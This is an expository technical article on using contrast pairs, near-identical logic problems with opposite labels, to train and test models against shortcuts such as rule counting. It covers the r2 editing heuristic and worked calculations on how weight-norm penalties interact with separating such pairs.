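# Contrast pairs with opposite labels: training and testing against reasoning shortcuts, and the conflict with weight-norm regularisation

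## Shortcuts, contrast pairs and weight norms

A contrast pair is two almost identical inputs with opposite correct labels. Machine-learning researchers use these pairs to test whether a model does its task or follows an easier rule that mostly gives the same answers. They also add the pairs to training data in the hope that the easier rule will no longer work. Here is an example from a toy logic problem.

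Two facts hold: the pump is on, and the valve is open. Three rules apply:

- If the pump is on and the valve is open, water flows.
- If water flows, the wheel turns.
- If the lamp is on, the bell rings.

The answer to "Does it follow that the wheel turns?" is yes, because the facts imply that water flows, and if water flows, the wheel turns. If we change only the middle rule, to "If the lamp is on, the wheel turns", water still flows but nothing implies that the lamp is on, so the answer becomes no.

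Both versions have two facts, six distinct statements and three rules, exactly one of which concludes that the wheel turns. A model that uses only these counts must give the same answer to both, so it gets one of them wrong.

### Counting as a shortcut

*On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) explains why a model can do rather well on ordinary data by counting rules. Its problems, like the toy one, consist of a list of facts, a list of if-then rules, a query (the statement to prove) and a label, which records whether the facts and rules prove the query. Adding a rule can create new conclusions but never removes old ones, a property logicians call the monotonicity of entailment. So the more rules a problem has, the more likely any particular statement is to follow.

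In one collection of problems with randomly drawn facts and rules, the query followed from the facts and rules in 49.9% of the problems with 38 rules and 92.7% of those with 80. Answering "yes" whenever there are more than about forty rules therefore beats guessing, without any attempt at a proof. Combining several statistics works even better. The query followed in 90.8% of the problems with 15 facts, and in 99.1% of those that also had 58 rules and an average rule length within a narrow band.

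A shortcut is a rule that predicts the label on the training data without doing the intended task. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues give a visual example in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020). Suppose a model must distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons, and the moons in the training pictures are always smaller. The model could go by shape or count white pixels. Testing on more pictures from the same source can't show which rule it uses, but an out-of-distribution test, which uses inputs generated differently from the training data, can. If the sizes are randomised, counting pixels fails while going by shape still works.

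Counting rules in a logic problem is a shortcut similar to counting pixels in a picture. The pixel count predicts the label only because of how the pictures happened to be drawn, whereas Zhang and colleagues point out that the rule count should predict the label in any dataset that wasn't deliberately built to remove the correlation.

A model might use superficial features or graph statistics to predict the answer. Superficial features, written φ(x) for an input x, are counts and similar summaries, such as the number of rules, the number of facts and how often the query appears. Graph statistics summarise the shape of the problem when it is drawn as a network of arrows from premises to conclusions. One example is the branching factor, the average number of statements per rule, with each fact counted as a rule of length one. Long rules are harder to trigger, so random problems with a high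 branching factor tend to have the answer "no". But the branching factor doesn't determine the answer, since it is 1.8 in both versions of the wheel problem.

Structural features record what determines the label, in this case which facts and rules derive which conclusions. The literature uses this term inconsistently. In *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, Vompa and Tammet (2026) use "structural features" for graph statistics, which they class as spurious, and also for what a model should rely on instead. Only the second sense is useful for asking whether a model has learned to reason.

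### Edits that change the label and edits that keep it

A contrast pair is a near-collision when its two members have almost the same superficial features, so that the difference Δφ between them is small. Vompa and Tammet produce near-collisions in bulk with their r2 heuristic, which turns a logic problem into a near-identical one with the opposite answer. The wheel pair is an extreme case because its totals match exactly.

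Language researchers had the same idea earlier. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid people to change documents only as much as needed for a different label to apply. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, asked dataset creators to edit their own test items in small ways that typically change the correct answer.

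Kaushik and colleagues also borrow a criterion from causal reasoning, by which a feature is spurious if changing it by hand would not change the correct label. In the wheel problem, the rule count is spurious because adding ten more rules about the bell raises it from 3 to 13 without affecting whether the wheel turns.

Adding bell rules keeps the label, while swapping the middle rule changes it. A good model should ignore the first kind of edit and react to the second. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) precisely defines the two ways a model can fail at this. Suppose the model classifies an input x correctly, and x* is an edited copy within some small distance ε of x. The model is too sensitive if its answer changes when the true label doesn't, and too invariant if its answer stays the same when the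 true label changes. Most work on adversarial examples (inputs that an attacker alters slightly to fool a model) deals with excess sensitivity, whereas contrast pairs test for excess invariance. For this reason, Gardner and colleagues describe adversarial examples as "almost the methodological opposite" of their contrast sets.

Telling the model to ignore small changes does not treat both problems at once, because the size of a change is a poor guide to whether it affects meaning. Shuffling the rules in a logic problem moves nearly every word without altering the answer, while changing one premise can flip it. Tramèr and colleagues give an image example in which changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5. They also prove that constructing a distance that always places inputs with the same label closer together than inputs with different labels is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier.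 Ignoring all small changes is therefore likely to cause errors on contrast pairs, and keeping a model's weights small roughly amounts to doing this.

### Scores, margins and weight norms

The link between weights and sensitivity is easiest to see in a linear classifier. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results together with a constant b, and answers "yes" if the total is positive:

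s(x) = w·φ(x) + b

For example, the classifier might use two features, the number of rules and the number of facts, with weights 0.1 and 0.2 and with b = −6. A problem with 60 rules and 10 facts scores 6 + 2 − 6 = 2, so the classifier answers yes. A problem with 20 rules and 5 facts scores 2 + 1 − 6 = −3, so it answers no.

The decision boundary is the set of points where the score is zero, and the margin is how far the score is on the correct side of zero. If y is +1 when the right answer is yes and −1 when it is no, the margin is y·s(x). Both versions of the wheel problem score 0.3 + 0.4 − 6 = −5.3, so the margin is 5.3 on the unprovable version and −5.3 on the provable one. No choice of weights would get both right, because φ is the same for both.

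The weight norm ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector, here √(0.1² + 0.2²), or about 0.22. Doubling w and b doubles every margin without changing any answer, so a margin means little without the norm. Dividing the margin by the norm gives the geometric distance from the point to the boundary, which rescaling does not change. To find the classifier whose boundary is farthest from the nearest training point, one can require every margin to be at least 1 and then minimise ‖w‖. This is why people use "largest-margin solution" and "smallest-norm solution" interchangeably.

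In a second example, one of the two features is structural and equals +1 if the rules derive the query and −1 if they do not. The other is superficial and equals +1 if there are many rules and −1 if there are few. Suppose the features always agree in the training data, so that problems with many rules are provable and problems with few are not. The smallest-norm weights that give every point a margin of 1 are then (0.5, 0.5), with norm 0.71, so half of the score comes from the rule count.

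The next step is to edit a problem of each type so that its answer flips while its length stays the same. The two edited problems complete a four-point arrangement that Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, use as an abstract version of cows and camels on grass and sand. The old weights score exactly zero on both new points. The smallest-norm solution is now (1, 0), which has norm 1 and gives the rule count no weight.

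So in this toy setting, contrast pairs and a preference for small weight norms work together as intended. But the example gives the classifier the structural feature as an input, on the same scale as the count. A real network receives text and has to compute that feature, using weights that also add to the norm.

### Norm penalties, and gradient descent without them

There are two standard ways to keep weights small. L2 regularisation adds a penalty to the training loss L(w), which measures how badly the model fits the data, so that training minimises

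L(w) + (λ/2)‖w‖²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Weight decay leaves the loss alone and changes the update instead, shrinking all the weights by a small fixed fraction at every step alongside the usual move down the gradient.

An L2 penalty and weight decay are equivalent for plain stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a small batch of data, once λ is adjusted for the learning rate (the size of the steps), so people often use the names interchangeably. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017) showed in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* that the equivalence does not hold for Adam, a popular optimiser that rescales each weight's gradient by its past size. Adam rescales the gradient of the penalty too, so weights with large gradients shrink less than they should. Their variant, AdamW, applies the decay separately. Vompa and Tammet trained their logic models with AdamW,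 which matters a little for arguments about norms because AdamW does not penalise ‖w‖ in the L2 sense. According to *Implicit Bias of AdamW* (2024), if AdamW converges, it converges to a candidate solution of a different problem, which is to minimise the loss while keeping the size of the largest weight under a bound.

Gradient descent tends towards large margins even without a penalty. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proved this for linear classifiers on separable data, meaning data that some choice of weights classifies perfectly. The usual loss for such a classifier falls roughly as e to the power of minus the margin, so it never quite reaches zero, and training can always lower it by making the weights longer. The norm therefore grows without limit, while the direction of w converges to the largest-margin solution. This happens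 because, once all the margins are large, the points with the smallest margins contribute almost all of the remaining loss, so nearly every further step goes towards improving them. The convergence is very slow, with the gap shrinking roughly in proportion to 1/log t, where t is the number of steps.

"Smallest norm" therefore describes the direction of the weights, since their actual norm grows without bound. An explicit penalty stops this growth. If λ is tiny, the weights still point close to the largest-margin direction. With a larger λ they generally do not, and a classifier may then minimise the penalised loss by accepting a poor margin, or an error, on a few difficult pairs so that its other weights can be smaller.

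It is less clear how far this carries over to real networks. In *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, Lyu and Li (2019) extended a weaker form of the result to networks whose output scales as a fixed power of their weights. In *Watch Your Step*, Gronich and Vardi (2026) proved that Adam's leaning depends on how the learning rate changes during training. In deep linear networks of more than two layers, Adam with a constant rate does not maximise any margin in the usual sense, and the solution it reaches depends on its starting weights.

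D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) argue in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?* that weight decay is never useful as an explicit regulariser in modern networks and helps only by changing the course of training. In layers that normalise their outputs, multiplying the weights by ten may not change what the network computes. The argument that regularisation reduces sensitivity by discouraging large weights is sound for a linear classifier but only a rough guide for bigger models.

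Contrast pairs and a norm penalty together might push a model towards structure, because the pairs make the shortcut require large weights and the penalty discourages them. They might instead leave the model with nothing it can easily learn, or with another shortcut that needs smaller weights.

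## How near-identical logic problems with opposite answers are built

The r2 heuristic edits the logic problems introduced above, which Zhang and colleagues call SimpleLogic. Each problem has facts, if-then rules, a query and a label. A rule, such as "A and B imply C", has one to three premises and one conclusion, and can't contain "or" or "not". Logicians call such rules definite clauses, a type of Horn clause. Without "not", nothing in a problem can contradict the query, so "unprovable" only means that the query doesn't follow from the facts and rules.

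In the English version, the statements are adjectives applied to someone called Alice, and a rule might read "If smart and cautious, sad." The adjectives come from a list of 150, and their meanings don't affect the answer. A problem uses between 5 and 30 of them and has at most four times as many rules as adjectives.

Forward chaining solves such a problem mechanically. It starts from the facts, applies every rule whose premises are all known, adds the conclusions to what is known, and repeats until it derives the query or a round adds nothing new. Zhang and colleagues set the weights of BERT, a language model with 12 layers, by hand so that it carried out one round per layer, and this network solved every problem that needed up to ten rounds. So if a trained BERT fails on problems that need six rounds, the cause isn't a lack of capacity.

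### Rule-Priority and Label-Priority

Large SimpleLogic problems so outnumber small ones that over 99.99% of the problems in a uniform random sample would have 30 statements and 120 rules. Zhang and colleagues therefore wrote two generators that also cover the smaller sizes.

Rule-Priority (RP) first chooses how many statements, facts and rules to use, picking each number uniformly at random from its range. It then generates the facts, rules and query at random and runs forward chaining to find the label.

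Label-Priority (LP) works in the opposite order, first marking every statement true or false and then drawing rules consistent with the marks. Vompa and Tammet's implementation arranges the statements in ordered levels. Each statement above the lowest level gets one rule whose premises come from the level below and have the same mark as the statement, so true statements follow from true ones. The generator then adds distractor rules, rejecting any that would let true premises prove a statement marked false. The facts are the true statements in the lowest level. LP problems therefore contain a layered chain of rules among the distractors, unlike RP problems, whose rules are connected at random.

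Either generator can in principle produce any SimpleLogic problem, and forward chaining solves them all. A model that had learned forward chaining from RP problems should therefore also solve LP problems. Zhang and colleagues trained BERT on each kind and measured its accuracy (in percent) by the number of reasoning steps a problem needs:

| Trained on | Tested on | 0 steps | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
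|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP | RP | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| RP | LP | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| LP | LP | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| LP | RP | 97.3 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |
| RP and LP | LP* | 98.1 | 92.5 | 65.8 | 55.2 |

Accuracy is nearly perfect when the training and test problems come from the same generator, and can fall almost to chance when they don't. Training on both RP and LP problems didn't solve this. The model in the last row scored at least 95.6% at every depth on a mixture of the two, but did little better than guessing on the deepest problems from LP*, a slightly altered LP with more alternative routes to a conclusion. T5, another language model, behaved similarly.

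To test whether BERT was counting rules, Zhang and colleagues built a version of the RP data in which half the problems were provable at each rule count up to 80. On six-step problems, the RP-trained model's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 88.3% on the balanced test set. A model trained on the balanced data scored 68.1% on six-step LP problems, compared with 57.3% for the RP-trained model. Counting rules was therefore part of what BERT had learned, but 68.1% is still poor, so removing this one shortcut wasn't enough.

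Removing more shortcuts this way soon takes too much computation. The method discards provable problems wherever they are in the majority, which leaves only 339 of the 2,322 problems with 80 rules. Keeping the original number of problems and the same spread of sizes meant generating ten times as many, which took 20 hours on a 40-core machine. Going up to 110 rules would have meant generating more than a hundred times as many. Balancing the number of facts, the branching factor and the number of rules together would require at least 55.6 times as many problems for just one combination of values.

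### Balancing by depth

Proof depth needs a separate correction, because deep proofs are so rare in random problems that the training data would otherwise contain hardly any. Vompa and Tammet found that the number of RP problems falls exponentially with proof depth. The same happened when they fixed every problem at 30 statements, 30 rules and 3 facts, so the drop isn't a side effect of mixing large and small problems.

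The obvious remedy is to include equal numbers of problems at each depth, but this requires defining depth for a query that has no proof. Zhang and colleagues defined it as how far a backward search goes before it fails. The search starts from the query and looks for rules that conclude it, then for rules that conclude the premises of those rules, and so on. But this search can go deep even when forward chaining from the facts stops almost at once. Vompa and Tammet found that when RP problems were balanced by backward depth, most of the unprovable ones allowed very few rounds of forward chaining. A model could then predict "provable" whenever many rounds were possible.

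Logical depth, written δ, is measured by forward chaining for both provable and unprovable queries. For a provable query, δ is the round in which the query first appears. For an unprovable one, it is the last round that adds anything new. The generator discards surplus problems until there are 50,000 for each label at each depth from 0 to 6, or 700,000 in all.

This equalises the work for a solver that stops when it reaches the query, but provable problems still tend to allow more rounds of forward chaining in total. In a provable problem with δ = 2, forward chaining could often continue for several more rounds after finding the query, whereas in an unprovable one with δ = 2 it can't. A model would have to do much of the actual reasoning to use this clue, so it isn't an easy shortcut.

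Juran, Kachler and Sileo (2026), in *Certify What You Plant*, also had to balance the labels of deep problems to remove a shortcut. Their main finding is that a generator's stated depth can be misleading, because many generators create a proof of the desired length and then add distractors without checking whether a shorter proof exists. RP and LP avoid this error when the depth is determined afterwards by forward chaining, because forward chaining reaches the query in the earliest possible round. But even the depth of the shallowest proof doesn't show how many different proofs exist, which matters a great deal when a small edit has to break them all.

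### Editing problems instead of discarding them

If every problem were paired with a copy that had the same statistics and the opposite label, no problems would have to be discarded, and the dataset would only double in size. Half of the problems with 80 rules would be provable, as would half of those with 80 rules and 15 facts, and so on for any other combination of statistics that the two problems in each pair share.

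Selsam, Lamm and colleagues (2018), in *Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision*, had already built pairs like this for a different logic task. A satisfiability problem is a list of clauses such as "x or not-y or z", and the question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. Their generator adds random clauses until the problem becomes unsatisfiable. The earlier clauses still have a solution, which must make every part of the last clause false. Flipping any one part of that clause, say from x to not-x, therefore makes the problem satisfiable again. With 40 variables, the two problems in a pair differ in one place out of about a thousand.

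Selsam and colleagues chose this design so that crude statistics would be useless, and the results suggest that it worked. An LSTM, an older type of neural network, couldn't get above 50% even on its own training problems. Their own network, which is built to ignore the order of clauses and the names of variables, learned to search for solutions from the same pairs and reached 85%. They used an L2 penalty with a coefficient of only 10⁻¹⁰, so the experiment hardly tests how such pairs combine with a strong norm penalty.

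Negation is also a simple way to edit problems written in ordinary English. *Investigating the Robustness of Deductive Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes negating premises by hand, for example by changing "All men are mortal" to say that all men are immortal, which reverses the answer. Such an edit also contradicts common knowledge, so it tests whether a model relies on the text or on prior knowledge.

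Neither trick works in SimpleLogic, which has no negation. Changing an answer there requires adding, removing or replacing facts or rules, or asking a different question. A single addition or removal changes the counts that should be the same in both problems, so the r2 heuristic generally combines an edit that changes the answer with another that restores the counts.

### The r2 heuristic step by step

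Vompa and Tammet use different methods depending on the generator and on the direction of the change:

| Generator | Change of label | Method | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| LP | Provable to unprovable | Remove one rule, add a distractor | 80.3% |
| LP | Provable to unprovable | Change the query | 19.5% |
| LP | Unprovable to provable | Add one rule, remove another | 100% |
| RP | Provable to unprovable | Greedy removal with compensation | 97.9% |
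| RP | Unprovable to provable | Add one rule, remove another | 100% |

For a provable LP problem, the procedure tries rules in random order until it finds one whose removal makes the query unprovable. It removes that rule and adds a distractor that also concludes the query, made by merging existing rules such as "E implies F" and "F implies Q" into "E implies Q". The distractor must not make the query provable again.

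Changing a single rule can make a provable query unprovable only if every proof of the query uses that rule. Juran and colleagues call a proof step mandatory if the conclusion can't be derived without it, and they found that long proofs may contain few such steps. In FLD×2, a generated dataset, problems with a stated depth of five had only about two mandatory steps on average. When an LP problem has no rule that every proof uses, r2 keeps the facts and rules the same and picks a different, unprovable statement as the query.

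Provable RP problems often have several independent proofs, so r2 removes facts or rules one at a time, for up to 100 rounds, until no proof is left. At each step it favours the removal that leaves the greatest logical depth, because otherwise the unprovable copies would be shallow and depth would again reveal the label. After removing a rule, it adds a replacement with 80% probability. The replacement has the same conclusion but different premises, which r2 takes from as deep in the graph as possible without completing a proof. After removing a fact, it adds another fact with 90% probability, again choosing the one that leaves the most depth.

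The probabilities are below 100% because strict replacement would sometimes make the task impossible. For example, if all five statements in a problem are facts and r2 removes the query, the only fact it can add is the query itself. When the search fails, the original problem stays in the data unchanged, which presumably explains the missing 2.1% of provable RP problems.

Making an unprovable problem provable is easier. The procedure adds one rule that derives the query from already provable statements, then removes an existing rule that also concludes the query. For RP problems, the premises of the new rule must match the problem's logical depth, so that the new proof isn't conspicuously short.

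Vompa and Tammet made new edited copies for each of their 15 passes through the training data, which took about 12 hours on 20 processor cores. They describe the heuristic as generally difficult to implement, and it needs a solver that can check every label. Researchers have mostly relied on people for edits to ordinary prose.

### A worked example

Take a problem with the facts A and B, the query Q and five rules:

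1. A and B → C
2. C → D
3. D → Q
4. E → F
5. F → Q

Forward chaining derives C in the first round, D in the second and Q in the third, so the query is provable with δ = 3. Nothing derives E, so rules 4 and 5 never apply.

The LP method searches at random for a rule whose removal breaks the proof. Removing rule 4 would change nothing, but removing any of the first three would break it. If the search selects rule 2 (C → D), forward chaining derives C and stops. To restore the number of rules, the procedure merges rules 4 and 5 into the distractor E → Q, which is harmless because E is unprovable.

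| | Original | Edited copy |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | 2 | 2 |
| Rules | 5 | 5 |
| Distinct statements | 7 | 7 |
| Branching factor | 1.86 | 1.86 |
| Rules that conclude Q | 2 | 3 |
| Logical depth | 3 | 1 |
| Label | Provable | Unprovable |

The match is good but not perfect, because the copy has a lower logical depth and an extra rule that concludes the query. Removing rule 3 instead of rule 2 would have kept the number of rules concluding Q at two and left a depth of 2. Among the removals that break this proof, removing rule 3 leaves the most depth, which is the criterion used in the greedy method for RP.

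Query alteration would have kept all five rules and asked about F instead of Q. The two problems would then have the same facts and rules, so only statistics about the query could differ.

If the original also had the rule B → Q, removing any single rule would leave Q provable, either directly from B or through C and D. The LP method would then change the query instead. The greedy method for RP can also remove facts, and removing the fact B would block both routes.

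We can also go in the other direction, starting from the edited copy. Its provable statements are A, B and C, of which C is the deepest. Adding C → Q makes the query provable in two rounds, and removing E → Q brings the number of rules back to five. The result is a valid partner for the copy, but it differs from the original problem.

### What happens to the correlations

Vompa and Tammet calculated how strongly ten statistics correlate with the label, on a scale from −1 to 1. A positive value means that provable problems tend to have more of the feature. These are the results for six of them:

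| Feature | RP originals | RP copies | RP combined | LP originals | LP copies | LP combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of rules | 0.277 | −0.247 | 0.019 | 0.416 | −0.410 | 0.004 |
| Number of facts | 0.123 | −0.070 | 0.030 | −0.171 | 0.174 | 0.001 |
| Appearances of the query | 0.431 | −0.298 | 0.078 | −0.068 | 0.015 | −0.026 |
| Rules that conclude the query | 0.486 | −0.270 | 0.131 | 0.090 | −0.125 | −0.022 |
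| Ratio of rules to facts | −0.139 | −0.024 | −0.100 | 0.437 | −0.434 | 0.003 |
| Branching factor | 0.082 | −0.131 | −0.021 | 0.102 | −0.115 | −0.003 |

The original problems help to explain why BERT did so badly when trained on one generator and tested on the other. In RP, a query that appears often is much more likely to be provable, while in LP it is slightly less likely. The correlation between provability and the ratio of rules to facts also changes sign. Regularities like these, learned from one generator, would be useless or misleading on the other. They aren't stable even within RP. Zhang and colleagues found that problems with a higher branching factor were less often provable, but here the correlation is weakly positive, perhaps because balancing by depth changed the mix of problems.

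In the LP problems, the correlation between the number of rules and the label is 0.416 for the originals and −0.410 for the copies. This reversal follows from the pairing alone, although Vompa and Tammet present it as the heuristic's underlying strategy. If each copy has exactly the same number of rules as its original and the opposite label, the correlation must change sign and keep its size. The two correlations cancel in the combined data.

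Where they don't quite cancel, the remainder measures how much the editing changed the feature. Write d for the average difference between the provable and the unprovable member of a pair, and σ for the feature's standard deviation (its typical spread) in the combined data. Since half the labels are provable, the combined correlation is

r = d / 2σ

The number of rules in RP has r = 0.019, so the provable member has more rules by only about 4% of a standard deviation. The number of rules that conclude the query has r = 0.131, a difference of about 26% of a standard deviation.

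This larger remainder is probably hard to avoid, because a random problem may have no rule that concludes the query. The query is then unprovable unless it is a fact. If r2 makes it provable by adding a rule, the number of rules that conclude the query rises from zero to one, and there is no existing one to remove in exchange. The figure for the ratio of rules to facts in RP also barely improves, from −0.139 to −0.100, possibly because r2 sometimes removes a fact without replacing it, which can double the ratio in a problem with two facts.

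This ratio is one of the graph statistics that Vompa and Tammet call "structural", so its remaining correlation is a possible shortcut, not a sign that the edited data preserve the structure a model should learn.

Correlations near zero don't rule out shortcuts either. As Vompa and Tammet point out, a non-linear model might learn to tell originals from edited copies. It could then treat a high number of rules as a sign of "provable" in the originals and "unprovable" in the copies. The edits may well leave traces that make this possible, such as a distractor that merges two neighbouring rules, or replacement rules with unusually deep premises. Training a separate classifier to tell originals from copies would test this directly. If it did no better than chance, this worry would mostly disappear.

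An average difference of zero can also hide large differences within individual pairs. If the provable member has ten more rules in half the pairs and ten fewer in the other half, rule count no longer correlates with the label, even though no pair has nearly identical members. This matters because the argument that shortcuts require large weights depends on how close the two members of each pair are.

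## Why separating a near-identical pair takes large weights

Vompa and Tammet argue that near-collisions make shortcuts expensive, and the argument takes only a few lines. Consider a linear classifier with weights w on the superficial features φ, and a contrast pair whose members differ by Δφ. The constant b adds the same amount to both scores, so the scores differ by exactly w·Δφ. To keep them at least ε apart, the classifier needs

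|w·Δφ| ≥ ε

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths, so |w·Δφ| ≤ ‖w‖‖Δφ‖. Putting the two together gives

‖w‖ ≥ ε/‖Δφ‖

A margin of 1 on each side means that the provable problem scores at least 1 and the unprovable one at most −1. The gap ε between their scores is then at least 2, so the classifier needs ‖w‖ ≥ 2/‖Δφ‖. Halving ‖Δφ‖, the difference between the two problems, doubles this minimum norm. The minimum is enough only if w points exactly along Δφ.

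According to Vompa and Tammet, when something limits the weight norm, either the classifier fails to reach the margin on the pair, or its weights grow anyway and it becomes oversensitive to incidental differences between other problems. They conclude that a model should learn internal features that move the two members of the pair apart, so that a simple linear classifier is enough.

### A worked example

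Vompa and Tammet give no numbers, so this example uses made-up ones. Suppose the rule count has a standard deviation of 20, and we standardise it by subtracting the mean and dividing by 20. If a provable problem has one more rule than its unprovable partner, it is 0.05 higher on this scale, so we can place the pair at +0.025 and −0.025. This gap is realistic, since the average difference in the edited RP data is about 0.04.

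With a single weight w and no constant, training minimises the average logistic loss plus an L2 penalty with λ = 0.1:

J(w) = log(1 + e^(−0.025w)) + 0.05w²

A margin of 1 requires w = 40, which makes the penalty 0.05 × 1600 = 80. A classifier with w = 0 scores every problem at zero and has a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. Separating the pair can therefore reduce the loss by at most 0.69, far less than the penalty of 80.

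At the optimum, the loss falls as fast as the penalty rises with increasing w. Near w = 0, the loss falls by about 0.025 × ½ per unit of weight and the penalty rises by 0.1w, so w ≈ 0.125. If the classifier instead had a structural feature equal to +1 for the provable problem and −1 for the unprovable one, the condition would be 1/(1 + e^w) = 0.1w, which gives w ≈ 1.63.

| | Rule count (±0.025) | Structural feature (±1) |
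|---|---|---|
| Weight needed for a margin of 1 | 40 | 1 |
| Penalty at that weight | 80 | 0.05 |
| Optimal weight | 0.125 | 1.63 |
| Margin at the optimum | 0.003 | 1.63 |
| Probability given to the right answer | 50.1% | 84% |
| Objective at the optimum | 0.692 | 0.312 |

So the classifier that uses the rule count misses the margin, as Vompa and Tammet predict. It still gets both answers right, because any positive w puts the two problems on the correct sides of zero. But missing the margin means the rule count has almost no influence, so nearly anything else in the problem can outweigh it.

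If the classifier has both features, the optimal weights are proportional to the sizes of the features. The structural feature is 40 times as large as the other feature and gets a weight 40 times as large, so it contributes 1,600 times as much to the score. In the earlier toy example, where both features were ±1 and always agreed, each contributed half.

If w is forced up to 40, adding a single irrelevant rule to a problem raises its score by 2, which multiplies the odds of "provable" by about seven. Adding twenty raises the score by 40, which makes the classifier practically certain of "provable" regardless of whether a proof exists.

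This depends on the strength of the penalty. With λ below about 0.0005, about 200 times weaker than in the example, w = 40 would give a lower total loss than w = 0. Even without a penalty, gradient descent would be slow to reach w = 40. The rule-count weight must move 40 times as far as the structural weight to reach a margin of 1, and its gradient is 40 times smaller at the same margin, so it needs about 1,600 times as many steps. Vompa and Tammet also count this kind of optimiser tendency as a form of norm control.

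### Many pairs, one set of weights

The bound applies to one pair at a time, but a classifier has to use the same weights for every pair. Vompa and Tammet don't work out the consequences, which change the argument quite a lot.

If Δφ is zero, as in the wheel problem, no weights can separate the pair. Even when Δφ isn't zero, there may be no weights that separate every pair. Suppose the provable member has one more rule than its partner in one pair and one fewer in another. The classifier then needs both 0.05w ≥ 2 and −0.05w ≥ 2, which no w satisfies.

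This remains true if the members of each pair differ by ten rules instead of one. Either pair alone would need a weight of only 4, but no single weight can separate both. So pairs can defeat a linear shortcut even if their members aren't close, as long as their differences point in opposite directions. In that case, the pairs work by decorrelating the shortcut feature from the label, and the weight norm is irrelevant.

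Even a difference that has the same direction in every pair may not help the classifier. For example, one pair might have 31 rules in the provable problem and 30 in the unprovable one, and another pair might have 61 and 60. The provable problem has more rules in both pairs, but no threshold on the rule count classifies all four problems correctly, because the classifier processes each problem separately and can't compare the one with 60 rules to its longer partner.

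The weight norm matters when the editing leaves a small, consistent trace across the whole dataset. If some statistic were +0.025 in every provable problem and −0.025 in every unprovable one, a weight of 40 would separate them all, and only a penalty or slow training would keep the model from learning that weight.

Rule counts in real data are very different. Suppose the counts for each label are roughly normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 and means of +0.025 and −0.025. Logistic regression without a penalty then gives the count a weight of 0.05 and predicts the label correctly 51% of the time. Adding the penalty from the worked example lowers the weight to about 0.036. This hardly matters, because the two groups overlap almost completely and the shortcut already fails without the penalty.

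Correlation and norm are still connected, and Vompa and Tammet's published correlations allow a rough calculation. Suppose a classifier on standardised features must achieve an average margin of 1, and half the problems are provable. Averaging the margins gives ½w·d ≥ 1, where d is the difference between the average provable and the average unprovable problem. Each entry of d is twice that feature's correlation with the label, so if r is the list of correlations, w·r ≥ 1 and therefore

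‖w‖ ≥ 1/‖r‖

Applying this to all ten statistics that Vompa and Tammet report gives the following minimum norms:

| | RP | LP |
|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Originals and edited copies | 5.3 | 21 |

At the penalty strength in the worked example, the minimum penalty for an average margin of 1 rises from about 0.08 to 1.4 for RP and from about 0.07 to 21 for LP. Both penalties now exceed 0.69, the loss from scoring every example zero, so reaching that margin gives a higher total loss than scoring everything zero. This fits Vompa and Tammet's claim, but it concerns averages across the dataset rather than the closeness of individual pairs, and it covers only linear use of these ten statistics.

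### The choice of units

The bound depends on the scale of the features. If we don't standardise the rule count, a difference of one rule is 1 instead of 0.05. The required weight then falls from 40 to 2 and the penalty from 80 to 0.2, even though the classifier gives the same scores. If the pair's counts were coded as ±0.5, a penalised classifier would use the count after all, with a weight of about 1.57 and an objective of about 0.50.

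The structural feature would also need a weight as large as the rule count's if it were rescaled from ±1 to ±0.025. So whether a shortcut needs large weights depends on how large its signal is relative to other signals, in the units the model uses.

The same problem arises in regression, where statisticians usually standardise features before applying a penalty. *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression* (Larsson and Wallin, 2025) shows that the method of standardising also matters. For yes-or-no features, the share of "yes" cases affects how strongly the penalty shrinks the coefficient. With an L2 penalty, dividing by the standard deviation reduces this effect but makes the estimates noisier. In a neural network, the scale of the internal features is itself set during training, so there is no fixed scale on which to measure Δφ.

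### The correct solution has to amplify the difference too

A version of the bound holds for any function, linear or not. The Lipschitz constant L of a function is the most its output can change per unit of change in its input. If two inputs are a distance D apart and their scores must differ by 2, then L ≥ 2/D.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues proved in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) that this minimum is achievable. Suppose inputs with different labels are always at least 2r apart. Let each input's score be its distance to the nearest input labelled "no" minus its distance to the nearest one labelled "yes", all divided by 2r. Every input then has a margin of at least 1, and the Lipschitz constant is 1/r, which is the minimum when the closest pair with different labels is exactly 2r apart.

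This function, unlike a linear classifier, can separate pairs whose differences point in opposite directions. Only the smallest distance between examples with opposite labels matters, so closeness is more important for flexible models than for linear ones.

But the function works by comparing distances to labelled examples, which has nothing to do with reasoning. The same bound applies to the true solution. r2 swaps only one of a problem's 35 rules, so a network that answers both versions correctly has to turn a small change in its input into a large difference in its output, whether it follows the proof or memorises the pair. Like the earlier toy example, the worked example leaves out the weights needed to compute the structural feature, because it supplies that feature as an input. Vompa and Tammet's bound shows that a linear classifier on φ needs large weights, but not that computing the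 proof would take smaller ones, and sometimes the shortcut has the smaller norm.

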